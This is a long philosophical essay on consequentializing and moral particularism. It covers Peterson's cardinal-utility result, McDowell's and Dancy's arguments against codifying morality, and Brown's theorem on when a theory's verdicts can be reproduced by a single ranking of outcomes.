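Portmore thinks that a theory restated as maximising value can keep even a Kantian rationale. In his "Kantsequentialism", the outcome in which I refuse to treat someone as a mere means ranks above the alternatives because persons are owed respect, and the refusal is right because no other outcome ranks higher. His view therefore implies that I may not murder one person to stop the mafia from murdering five.

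### Peterson's result and the asymmetry argument

Peterson begins by using numbers to rank acts. A theory might forbid Brutus to murder Caesar, permit him to imprison Caesar, and praise him for going beyond duty if he kindly asks Caesar to resign. These acts would get the numbers 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Peterson thinks such numbers can depend on consequences, because outcomes can include facts about promises, rights and duties.

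But Peterson considers an ordinal ranking inadequate, because averaging the results of a rule, choosing under uncertainty and adding up the value of several decisions all require numbers whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne proved in 1991 that every moral theory has a counterpart with such numbers, given certain assumptions about value and risk. Peterson thinks that many non-consequentialists would reject those assumptions, so he derives the numbers from doubt about which act is right.

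Suppose you believe in keeping promises and are nearly sure that you promised a librarian to return a book today. You might give a probability of 0.99 to the claim that returning it is the best act by your theory's lights, and 0.01 to the claim that keeping it is. Peterson assigns a probability of this kind to every act in a set of options. He then adopts an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for ordinary choices. If A is a smaller set of options inside B, and *x* is in A, then

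P(*x* is best in B) = P(*x* is best in A) × P(the best option in B is in A).

A diner who is equally likely to choose red or white wine, and then equally likely to choose either of two bottles of that colour, has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of choosing any particular bottle. The chance is the same if she picks at random from all four.

Let the utility *u*(*x*) be the probability that *x* is best in B, multiplied by any positive constant. Luce's axiom then implies that the probability of *x* being best in any smaller set is *u*(*x*) divided by the sum of the utilities in that set. Any other function with this property is a multiple of *u*, so the ratios between utilities are fixed. In the library book example, returning the book has 99 times the utility of keeping it.

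However, those ratios measure confidence, not moral importance. Someone who is 99% sure that they should return the book and 99% sure that they should not shoot an intruder gets a ratio of 99 to 1 in both cases. Peterson accepts that the conviction that murder is infinitely worse than its alternatives becomes a probability close to one. We cannot tell from that probability how much risk of murder a theory would tolerate, which is one of the questions he wanted cardinal utilities to answer.

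The axiom also excludes some ordinary patterns of doubt. Under the no-lying theory, for example, someone might have to choose between a statement that would save five people but has a 10% chance of being a lie, a plain truth that saves one person, and silence, which saves nobody. The statement has a 0.9 probability of being best, the plain truth has 0.1, and silence has 0 because the plain truth is always better. Without the plain truth, silence would have a 0.1 probability of being best. Luce's axiom then requires silence to have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the original choice, but its probability there is 0. Giving silence a tiny probability to allow for some mistake would still leave it well below 0.09. Peterson's proof also needs the probabilities of being best to add up to 1, which fails when a theory permits two acts that are tied for best. His theorem is therefore narrower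 than his conclusion that one can always assign cardinal utilities to acts whose moral status is uncertain.

In a related argument about policy, Lowry and Peterson (2012), in *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics*, argue that cost-benefit analysis, usually associated with utilitarianism, can take moral rights into account systematically. Of the three methods they discuss, they favour "input filters" and "output filters", which they claim can accommodate a wide range of theories of rights, including absolute ones. The no-lying theory already uses a filter, since it discards the lies before counting the people saved. But removing options with a filter is different from giving them low scores with a utility function, so the paper supports the flexibility of cost-benefit analysis more directly than the claim about utility functions.

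Peterson also formulates the asymmetry argument. Its first claim is that consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues by including them in outcomes. Its second is that theories based on rights, duties or virtues cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences. Consequentialism therefore seems preferable, and almost impossible to avoid. Peterson defends the first claim, but doubts that consequentialists should be pleased, because a theory that can match any verdict provides no specific guidance. He sees the benefit as methodological. A duty ethicist can use the consequentialist's tools to ask, for example, whether people should maximise the number of duties they actually fulfil or the number they can expect to fulfil.

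Peterson's evidence for the second half is a single footnote. Many versions of consequentialism would allow you to murder a friend to prevent enough other deaths, whereas standard theories of rights, duty and virtue always forbid it. This shows a difference between existing theories, but consequentializers are free to invent a new form of consequentialism for each theory they want to match. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason why their opponents may not invent new theories of duty.

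### Turning every theory into a Kantian one

Readers of *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* quickly saw the difficulty. One suggested a set of duties that forbids lying exactly when it would fail to maximise utility and requires lying when it would maximise utility. "Always choose the action that maximises utility" is itself a rule, and someone can treat obeying it as a duty.

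Portmore had already described the general method, which he called Kantianizing. Kant held that people should treat humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. Kantianizing a theory means taking whatever it considers relevant to an act's rightness and claiming that this determines whether the act treats humanity as an end. The Kantian version of utilitarianism says that we respect people as ends if and only if we give everyone's interests equal weight in maximising total utility. It reaches the same verdicts as utilitarianism but gives Kant's explanation for them.

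Hurley (2013) proposed another translation. A consequentialist ranks outcomes and evaluates acts by what they bring about, but one can apply the same ranking directly to the acts, without claiming that their value comes from their outcomes. Sachs's *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* (2008) uses a cruder translation, a list in the style of the Ten Commandments with one entry for every verdict. If the consequentialist theory forbids killing Jones, the list includes "don't kill Jones".

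Such a list is hard to recognise as a moral theory, and Shelly Kagan compared a similar construction to a shopping list. Baumann suggests making it more respectable with W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. The theory can then include a general duty not to lie, which some other duty outweighs whenever the consequentialist theory requires a lie. This works, but the weights come from the theory being copied, just as the rankings do in the Footian Procedure. Baumann also notes that some principles are too specific for the method. A theory on which acts are right only when they benefit God's chosen people cannot match a utilitarian theory on which the chosen people must sometimes suffer for everyone else.

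Sachs concludes that consequentializing can also help non-consequentialists. Suppose Portmore finds a ranking that makes an attractive set of verdicts consistent with the idea that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. A non-consequentialist who accepts the same verdicts can adopt the ranking too, and gain the same appeal. Sachs supports this by saying that consistency is transitive, which is false: "it is Tuesday" and "it is Wednesday" are each consistent with "it is raining", but not with each other. His list of commandments repairs the argument because it contains only the verdicts. Portmore's theory already combines those verdicts with the appealing idea, so the list must be consistent with that idea too.

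Consequentializers can still answer that consequentialism's appeal lies in its explanation of why acts are right or wrong, which is that the agent has reasons for preferring their outcomes. A Kantian can accept the ranking of outcomes but has to reject that explanation. This reply preserves a reason for preferring consequentialism but gives up the asymmetry argument, since being able to reproduce a rival's verdicts no longer counts in consequentialism's favour.

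## The view that morality cannot be written down in finite rules

A consequentializer can restate a moral theory only after someone has stated what the theory permits. Moral particularists doubt that anyone could state this completely. They reject the generalist view that morality depends on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces particularism to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that no theory can fully address every particular case.

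### McDowell's virtuous person

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from what a kind person knows. She notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason, without needing a further incentive such as a good reputation. Kindness also requires a sense of fairness. Sometimes respecting one person's right would upset someone else, and a kind person can tell when the right matters more. Because any of the virtues can bear on the same situation in this way, McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require.

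McDowell doubts that this sensitivity consists of knowing principles. On that view, a virtuous person combines a principle with a fact and deduces what to do: lying is wrong, this would be a lie, so I should not say it. McDowell finds it implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits into such principles. However subtle a code is, its author will meet cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. The author need not have changed their mind, because the code never fully captured what they thought.

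In *The Morality Machine*, Badger describes a classroom game in which his students ranked some moral principles and then applied their list to hard cases. Their most common demand was to rewrite the list for each case. Badger persuaded most of them to put respecting people's deepest commitments first, then minimising suffering, then promoting autonomy. He read this list as requiring them to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Some students wanted to add a ban on causing suffering, which would forbid diverting the trolley, but Badger kept his original list. The ban would also apply if the trolley would only cut off the one person's foot, and he suspects that many people who would not kill to save five would be less troubled by maiming. A ban on "significant" suffering might allow for this, but somebody would then have to decide whether losing a foot is significant.

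McDowell also rejects fixed rankings of concerns. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. On McDowell's account, the friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters, and no ranking drawn up beforehand could pick out the right fact in every situation. Other considerations may not count at all. When a courageous person stands firm, she sees the danger on that occasion as no reason to run, rather than as a reason that is outweighed.

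One objection is that judgements with no principle behind them cannot be consistent. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers all fitted the ordinary rule, and he would have said that he was adding 2 each time, but neither fact guaranteed that he would write 1002 next. People agree on how to continue the series because they share a sense of which things are similar, and McDowell thinks that moral judgement depends on the same shared sense.

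This answers the objection, but it does not show that morality is uncodifiable. Following the rule "add 2" also depends on a shared sense of similarity, yet a one-line program can produce the series. The claim that every code will fail rests on McDowell's remark that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". Tuck (2025) observes in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement* that philosophers in this debate often rely on what they find obvious or intuitive. People who have tried to write a moral code may share McDowell's expectation, but they have only tried fairly short ones.

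### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy bases his argument for particularism on holism about reasons, the doctrine that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

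Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, cites a pair of moral cases from Dancy. In the first, you have borrowed a book, which is a reason to return it to the lender. In the second, you learn after borrowing the book that the lender stole it. Dancy thinks that your having borrowed it is then no reason to return it, rather than a reason that others outweigh.

The difference can affect what you should do. Suppose a utility function gives 5 points for returning a borrowed book to its lender and deducts 1 for a tiresome journey. If the lender owns the book, going scores 4 and staying at home scores 0, so you should go. If the lender stole the book and nobody can find the rightful owner, the function still gives 4 to returning it. But if Dancy is right, the 5 points should disappear, leaving −1, and you may stay at home.

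An easy repair is to have the function award the 5 points only if the lender did not steal the book. Holism therefore rules out functions that give every feature a fixed weight, but not functions whose weights depend on the context. Generalists likewise argue that principles can take context into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law.

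Particularists reply that we may never finish adding exceptions to a principle. A promise is a reason to do what you promised, unless the act is immoral, someone extracted the promise under duress, or you had promised not to keep your next three promises. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism* finds no obvious point at which the list ends, although it allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples. Its main objection is that even a finished principle would only guarantee that there is a reason somewhere, and would not be a reason. The absence of duress, for instance, does not count in favour of keeping a promise, but only enables the promise to count. This distinction matters for explaining why an act is right, but a guarantee is enough to reproduce moral verdicts.

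Whether holism threatens a finite code therefore depends on whether the number of relevant features is finite. If only finitely many features can ever matter, and each is either present or absent, a finite lookup table could give the verdict for every combination, even if whether each feature counts for or against an act depended on all the others. If the number of features is unlimited, no finite table could list every combination, though a finite rule might still cover them all.

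Some versions of particularism make a claim about finiteness. Richard Holton's principled particularism holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists must also deny that any finite formula can derive the overall verdict from the reasons in a situation. He thought this left them unable to say what a reason is. They describe a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, but he argued that nobody can explain this phrase without a formula for combining reasons. A particularist could answer that we often know how one fact changes a verdict without knowing a formula for every case. That would explain many particular reasons, but it is not evidence that no general formula exists.

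### Concepts with no precise definition

Moral indefinability is the view that no simple, precise and non-arbitrary theory resolves every moral dilemma acceptably. One argument for it is that moral intuitions evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, under selection pressures that sometimes conflicted, so principles drawn from these intuitions may give no consistent answer to unfamiliar problems. For example, killing children seems terrible and not having any seems fine, even if the two lead to roughly the same outcome. But human extinction seems terrible whether people die or simply stop being born. It is hard to find a single principle that fits both reactions.

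The other main argument is that many concepts have unclear boundaries. No definition cleanly separates tables from desks, benches and large flat rocks on stilts, and it is unclear whether viruses are alive. Moral concepts such as contentment depend on the details of human minds, which makes a precise definition even less likely. Asking what people would believe after ideal reflection does not help, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they may lead to very different ethical beliefs.

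These arguments do not rule out a finite code that is unattractive. A theory could apply one set of principles when fewer than a thousand lives are at stake and another when a thousand or more are. It would be precise and consistent, but the cut-off would be arbitrary. A program can also draw a sharp line through a vague concept. But if there is no correct place for the line, there are no correct verdicts about the cases near it. A utility function would then have to add verdicts to the morality instead of only representing those it already contains.

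### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave generalists a reply that does not depend on any particular principle. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) describes someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Her verdict changes twice, as a holist would expect, but each time because she has learned another non-moral fact.

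Most philosophers on both sides accept supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. It implies that each complete non-moral description has only one moral status, so in principle there is a list that pairs descriptions with verdicts. But the list might be infinite and follow no pattern, and both sides generally agree that such a list is not a set of principles.

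The pattern argument is based on how people learn words such as "right". They learn them from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new cases. If right acts shared nothing that set them apart from wrong ones, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their agreement about new cases would be a coincidence. So there must be a pattern, which somebody could in principle state.

McDowell had already considered how a pupil can learn so much from a few examples. He thinks assuming a hidden formula only makes this more mysterious, because the pupil would have to guess a formula that the teacher cannot state. In his view, the examples change which similarities the pupil notices, and this works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life.

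Other particularists deny that the pattern has to be visible in non-moral terms. According to the shapelessness thesis, the acts a moral word correctly applies to share no natural feature. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives a limited defence of this thesis against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Similarly, friends often agree about which new jokes are funny, although the funny ones share no arrangement of words. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism* compares moral concepts with the word "and", which people understand in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without relying on a core meaning.

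These replies make it credible that learners have no formula in mind and that no short formula exists. But something about each joke still has to make the listener laugh by acting on her senses and brain. A complete account of how her brain responds to jokes would describe a pattern, even if the pattern looked random to anyone who did not share her sense of humour. The number series shows why the account has to include her. The numbers up to 1000 do not determine on their own whether 1002 or 1004 comes next, though they may do so together with facts about the learner.

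### Finitely many reasons

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a middle position. They accept that a consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but argue that people could not have moral knowledge unless these changes followed a pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument, only a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of other factors can enable or defeat them in regular ways. Knowing that a particular lie is wrong presupposes only the default principle that lying is wrong, other things being equal. But McKeever and Ridge think that practical wisdom requires a full set of principles without exceptions, because they understand it to include reliably finding the right answer across the full range of new circumstances.

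Mark Schroeder objects that people regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles. He also thinks the argument assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Other critics treat wisdom as a skill that covers many situations but can fail in entirely new ones. This is a serious difficulty for the step to exceptionless principles, since all the wise people anyone has met have dealt with a limited range of human problems. If wisdom fails beyond that range, their success within it is little evidence of whether exceptionless principles cover the rest, though it does suggest that their judgements within the range follow some pattern.

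### Three claims about what cannot be written down

The arguments so far support claims of different strengths, which are easy to run together.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No short code exists | General principles, few enough to learn, that give the right verdict in every case when someone applies them mechanically |
| No program reproduces the judgements | A program of any length that gives the right verdict in every case |
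| No finite code exists | Any finite text that fixes the right verdict in every case, even if no program can work out what it implies |

The claim that a morality has no finite code is the strongest of the three. It implies that the morality has no program and no short code, since both would be finite texts. Neither of those weaker claims implies that there is no finite code. The halting morality has a finite code but no program, and a morality that fills an irregular table of a trillion rows has a program but no short code.

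McDowell's observation about codes, the classroom game and the growing list of exceptions to promises are evidence that no short code exists. They are much weaker evidence for the other two claims, because nobody has written a code with a trillion clauses and then found a case that it gets wrong. The finite formula that Berker says particularists must reject could be far too long for anyone to learn, so showing that no short code exists would not rule it out.

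### Simulating a wise person

Suppose that a wise person's brain and body produce her judgements, that they form a finite physical system, and that a program can simulate any such system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Then some program can read a description of a case, simulate her thinking about it, and output her verdict on each option. If she has not decided after a simulated year, the program outputs "undecided", so it always halts. Where she does reach verdicts, the 1/0 function turns them into utilities.

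If those premises are true, some program reproduces her judgements, and so some finite code does too. There may still be no short code. The program might consist mostly of numbers describing her brain cells and their connections, and contain no recognisable moral principle.

The simulation does not have to track every molecule. A virtuous person in McDowell's sense is reliable, so a tiny disturbance in her brain should not usually reverse her verdict. If a disturbance that small would reverse it in some case, she would be getting that case right partly by luck.

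McDowell's paper does not rule out such a program. In an aside about the number series, he accepts that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for expecting someone to continue the series correctly. He thinks describing the mechanism would still miss something about following a rule, because a person could write all the correct numbers while feeling that sheer habit had taken over. Similarly, a simulation might give all the right verdicts without capturing what it is to see that they are right, but a utility function only has to reproduce the verdicts.

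The premise about simulation is plausible but unproven. Seo and Thorson claim that humans satisfy the Extended Church-Turing Thesis, which says roughly that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any realistic physical process of computation. The argument about the wise person does not require the simulation to be efficient. An ordinary computer could simulate even a brain that used quantum computation, though perhaps extremely slowly. Seo and Thorson also follow Wittgenstein in holding that whether someone is obeying a rule depends on a community of language users. If so, the program may have to simulate a community too, which would make it longer but still finite.

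Language models provide some evidence about how well programs can predict moral judgements without a written list of principles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to use them this way. Larger models come close to people's aggregate preferences in the Moral Machine study, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. But the models' preferences are often nearly absolute where people's are more graded, and their agreement with people varies with the language of the prompt. A 2022 experiment on when it is acceptable to break a rule found that models predicted people's judgements better when prompted to reason step by step. These results show that a program can partly match human moral judgement without a short moral code, but not that it can match a wise person, whose verdicts may differ from the average survey answer.

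A follower of McDowell could say that the models go wrong because they do not share the way of life that leads people to generalize from examples in the same way. That may make it harder to learn morality from examples, but the simulation copies someone who has already learned it.

### What it takes to resist the argument

One way to resist is to deny that a program can simulate practical wisdom. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, define practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, as a power that nobody can turn into a program or into specifiable sequences of stimulus and response. They acknowledge that defenders of this view must accept a metaphysics in which some powers do not ultimately consist of regular sequences of events. But the definition cannot establish that anyone has such a power. If scientists simulated a wise person, she would lack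 *phronesis* in this sense, although she might be as good as ever at telling right from wrong. An interest in virtue does not require this metaphysics either. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue theory.

Someone who accepts that wisdom is physical could instead claim that the brain depends on a process no program can simulate even approximately. This is a claim about physics, and the difficulty of writing moral codes does not support it.

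A critic might also object to the program's input. McDowell's virtuous person looks at a situation and sees which fact matters, whereas whoever writes a description of it has already decided which facts to mention. This is a good objection to a program that reads short summaries, but a weaker one to a program that receives the same signals as the person's eyes and ears, since those signals carry only limited information in any finite time.

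The remaining option is to separate morality from anyone's judgement about it. *Can Morality Be Codified* defends an extreme particularism, the view that no true and coherent set of principles codifies morality itself. If even the wisest person would sometimes misjudge what is right, a perfect simulation of her would make the same mistakes, and there might be no finite code for moral truth. But McDowell's case for uncodifiability cannot show that moral truth has no finite code, because it is about what a virtuous person knows.

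## Whether one ranking of outcomes can reproduce a theory's verdicts

A moral theory can give a verdict on every choice even if no single ranking of outcomes reproduces those verdicts. A ranking orders any two outcomes the same way in every choice where both appear, so verdicts that come from a ranking must be consistent across choices. Brown proves exactly which conditions the verdicts must meet, and several familiar moral theories fail to meet them.

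He wanted to know whether consequentialism is empty. If consequentialists can copy any theory by adjusting what they count as good, then telling people to maximise the good seems to amount to telling them to do whatever is right.

### Brown's theorem

Brown lets consequentialists use "the good" for anything, as long as it is the one thing agents ought to maximise. He compares the term to "phlogiston", the name eighteenth-century chemists gave to a substance they thought all burning materials released. The chemists were wrong because no such substance exists. Similarly, a moral theory conflicts with consequentialism if it implies that there is nothing agents ought to maximise, or several such things.

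In his model, a theory of the good is a complete and transitive ranking of all possible worlds. A moral theory's rightness function R maximises a ranking if, for every agent and every finite set of worlds, the right worlds are exactly those that are at least as good as every other world in the set. The moral theory is consequentialist if its R maximises exactly one complete ranking.

No R can maximise two different complete rankings. If the rankings differ, some world *y* is at least as good as another world *x* on one ranking but worse on the other. When *x* and *y* are the only alternatives, *y* is right according to the first ranking and wrong according to the second.

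Brown's theorem states that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** if two agents choose from the same set of worlds, the same worlds are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every set contains at least one right world.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one set, then *y* is wrong in every set that contains *x*.

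A single ranking guarantees all three. Everyone who uses it gets the same verdicts, and a finite set always has at least one world at the top. If *x* is at the top of a set and *y* is not, then *x* is better than *y*, so *y* cannot be at the top of any set that includes *x*.

The other half of the proof constructs a ranking from the three conditions. Brown counts *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is right when the two are the only alternatives. The ranking is complete because, without dilemmas, at least one world in each pair must be right.

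To show that it is transitive, suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then *x* is right and *z* is wrong when an agent chooses between those two. Now let the agent choose from all three:

- *z* is wrong, by dominance, because *x* is available.
- *y* is wrong, because otherwise dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, where it is right.
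- *x* is wrong, because otherwise dominance would make *y* wrong in a choice between *x* and *y*, where it is right.

Every alternative is wrong, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas. The ranking must therefore be transitive.

The ranking also gives the correct verdicts in larger sets. If *x* is right in a set, no other world there is better, since dominance would then make *x* wrong. If *x* is wrong, some other world in the set is right. By dominance, *x* is also wrong in a choice between just those two, so it ranks below that world and is not among the best in the set. Agent neutrality means that a ranking constructed from one agent's choices gives the correct verdicts for every agent.

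### Rights and rankings for each agent

Many people think you may not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights of this kind side-constraints, and contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights" that would minimise the total number of violations.

Side-constraints conflict with agent neutrality. Suppose that only I violate a right in one world, and only you do in another. If we each had to choose between these worlds, I should choose the second and you should choose the first, so the verdict depends on who is choosing even though the alternatives are the same. All agent-relative theories have this feature, including the no-lying theory and the rule that Abe and Bert should each keep their own promises.

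Consequentializers answer by giving each agent their own ranking of outcomes, and Brown considers whether these rankings could reflect a single good. He compares this to a race, in which both runners have the same goal, winning, but each would achieve it by finishing ahead of the other. Similarly, everyone might have the goal of respecting rights, which each person achieves through their own conduct. The formal version ranks pairs of a world and an agent instead of worlds alone.

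Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. In the earlier example, Abe and Bert gave separate scores to broken promises. Subtracting another 1,000 from all of Bert's scores would not change what either of them should do, because each compares only his own scores. But it would rank all of Bert's outcomes below all of Abe's. Nobody ever has to choose between an outcome as Abe and an outcome as Bert, so the theory's verdicts cannot determine which combined ranking is correct. Brown concludes that under agent-relative theories, people should maximise many different things, one for each person.

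This is a reason not to call such theories consequentialist in Brown's sense, but it does not show that they lack utility functions. Even the simple no-lying example had two utility functions, A and B, and either would work. Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only in its last step, and without that step it still gives each agent a complete ranking whenever the theory satisfies the other two conditions.

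Brown admits that his treatment of agent neutrality may not be as charitable as it could be. He allows any agent to face any set of worlds, including worlds in which that agent never exists. If choice situations had to be realistic, perhaps Bert could not bring about any world that Abe could. There would then be no shared worlds on which to test agent neutrality, and the two agents' rankings could be joined into one, although its comparisons between Abe's outcomes and Bert's would still be arbitrary.

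### Satisficing

Some philosophers think that requiring the best outcome every time is too demanding. On a satisficing theory, an agent may choose a worse outcome as long as it is good enough. Brown invents a satisficing theory on which an act is right if and only if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. He applies this theory to two choices.

| Well-being | Beside 100 and 120 | Beside 100 and 60 |
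|---|---|---|
| 80 | Wrong | Right |

In the choice that includes 120, an act must produce at least 96 to be right, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When 60 replaces 120, the requirement falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. Dominance rules out this combination of verdicts. A single ranking would have to put 100 above 80 to match the first choice, but level with 80 to match the second.

A satisficer and a utilitarian can agree about how much well-being each outcome contains and that more is better. But the satisficer's rule, unlike the utilitarian's, does not always select only the outcomes with the most well-being. Brown therefore says that, on a satisficing theory, there is no such thing as the good, in the sense of something agents ought always to maximise. He recommends the same answer to other non-consequentialists, who can then avoid the paradoxical-sounding claim that people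 should sometimes do less good than they could.

### Incomplete and circular rankings

Dominance can also fail because some outcomes are not comparable. Brown describes someone who is sympathetic to utilitarianism but thinks that comparing one person's well-being with another's is meaningless. On this person's theory, an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

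| Outcome | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 |

When all three outcomes are available, X and Y are both right, and Z is wrong because X is better for Ann and no worse for Ben. But when only Y and Z are available, both are right, since each is better for a different person. Y therefore fails to dominate Z, although Y is right and Z is wrong in the larger set. The same problem arises for the student who may choose either music or medicine, even after the medical job improves slightly. Sider's self/other utilitarianism also violates dominance.

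Consequentialists could respond by using incomplete rankings, but they must then decide what it means to maximise one. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, Y and Z are both wrong when they are the only options, so the ranking produces dilemmas wherever it has gaps. If an act is right as long as no alternative is better, both are right, but dominance fails.

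Brown argues for the more permissive reading. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. You could complain if some other sight were more impressive. But if Stonehenge merely can't be compared with the cathedral, you have no complaint, because nothing surpasses what I showed you. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that such cases also matter because people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options.

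On the permissive reading, even the satisficing theory maximises an incomplete ranking. In this ranking, one outcome is better than another if and only if the other contains less than 0.8 times as much well-being. So 120 is better than 80, but neither 100 nor 80 is better than the other. Brown still denies that this makes the theory consequentialist, because the verdicts do not determine a unique ranking. Two outcomes with the same well-being could be equally good or impossible to compare, and the same acts would be right either way.

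An incomplete ranking may reproduce the verdicts, but assigning each outcome a number for an agent to maximise cannot. Y would need the same number as both X and Z, just as music would need the same number as both medical jobs. X and Z would then have equal numbers, although Z is wrong when X is available.

A circular ranking causes a different problem. Suppose a theory says that act A is morally better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and that an agent choosing between two acts must choose the better one. Then B is wrong when the only alternative is A, C is wrong when the only alternative is B, and A is wrong when the only alternative is C. If dominance holds, all three acts are wrong when the agent can choose any of them. The theory must therefore either violate dominance or imply a dilemma.

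Peterson proposes to represent dilemmas with such cycles. If each outcome ranks below another available outcome, then every act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if consequentialists may use intransitive rankings, which Brown denies. Unless two outcomes can each outrank the other, the proposal also requires at least three options, so it cannot represent a dilemma between only two. No utility function over the outcomes can represent a cyclic ranking.

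### What an outcome may include

Many breaches of dominance disappear if outcomes can include more detail. In an example Sen published in 1993, someone at a dinner would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. Taking the last apple would be rude, so she goes without. If there had been two, she would have taken one, even though going without would still have been an option.

Her choices look inconsistent only if "having an apple" is the same outcome in both cases. If "taking the last apple" is a different outcome from "taking one of two apples", she can rank going without an apple above the first and below the second. Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is what the person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes facts about the choice, such as who made it and what else was available.

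The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly notes that people care about politeness, which is not an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so a realistic description of the alternatives must include more than what the biscuit is like. He explains that Dietrich and List split each detailed alternative into an option and a context, and that the context is the same for every alternative in a given choice. They can then represent any theory in a very large class by specifying which properties matter in each context and how they matter, without having to treat the context as irrelevant.

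Satisficing can be represented in the same way. Producing 80 units of well-being when 120 were possible becomes a different outcome from producing 80 when at most 100 were possible. If every outcome's description includes the complete set of options, no outcome belongs to two different sets. Dominance then places no restriction on the theory, because it applies only when the same two outcomes appear in different sets. The 1/0 function avoids the restriction for this reason, since it scores an option within a particular situation.

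Brown resists making value relative to the set of options because the resulting ranking would not be unique, which is also why he resists making it relative to agents. Again, uniqueness matters more for defining consequentialism than for whether a utility function exists. A theory has to meet fewer of Brown's conditions if its scores can depend on more things, such as the agent or the available options.

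| What a score may depend on | What the theory must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Agent neutrality, no dilemmas, dominance |
| The outcome and the agent | No dilemmas, dominance |
| The outcome, the agent and the other options | No dilemmas |

The conditions in the top two rows guarantee rankings. Turning those rankings into numbers requires something like the numbering method for options that a program can list. In the last row, the 1/0 function gives the numbers directly.

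It therefore matters whether there is a limit on how finely outcomes can be divided. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The diner passes this test because she can reasonably care about being rude. A satisficer might pass it too, by arguing that wasting a chance to produce 40 extra units is worse than wasting a chance to produce 20. But a theory might permit taking an apple only when the number of available options is even. It is hard to see why anyone should care about that, so Broome's rule would not let the theory's defenders divide outcomes by counting options.

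A program could easily apply the even-number theory. So if Broome's rule is correct and a score may depend only on outcomes, some computable moralities have no utility function. Applying the rule also requires judging which preferences are rational, and people with different moral views may disagree about that.

A more permissive rule lets the description of an outcome include any non-moral fact an agent needs to apply a principle, but excludes moral verdicts. The description can then include "the last apple" but not "the wrong apple to take". Whether the number of options is even is a non-moral fact, so this rule would let the even-number theory have a ranking after all.

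A further question is whether the ranked outcomes should include motives. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* discusses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A virtuous customer also pays, so both do the right thing if we look only at their actions. But according to Aristotle, acting justly also requires acting for the right reasons, which the gangster does not do. Kant similarly distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it. Hurley argues that a ranking that leaves out motives cannot reproduce these evaluations, while one that includes them merely reproduces the original theory and is not a substantive form of consequentialism.

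Someone who only wants a utility function can accept the second half of this argument, since the function is meant to reproduce the theory. But the options must then include motives as well as acts. A customer would have to be able to choose between "pay out of respect for the barista" and "pay to avoid trouble", and it is not obvious that people can choose their motives.

### Choices in which every option is wrong

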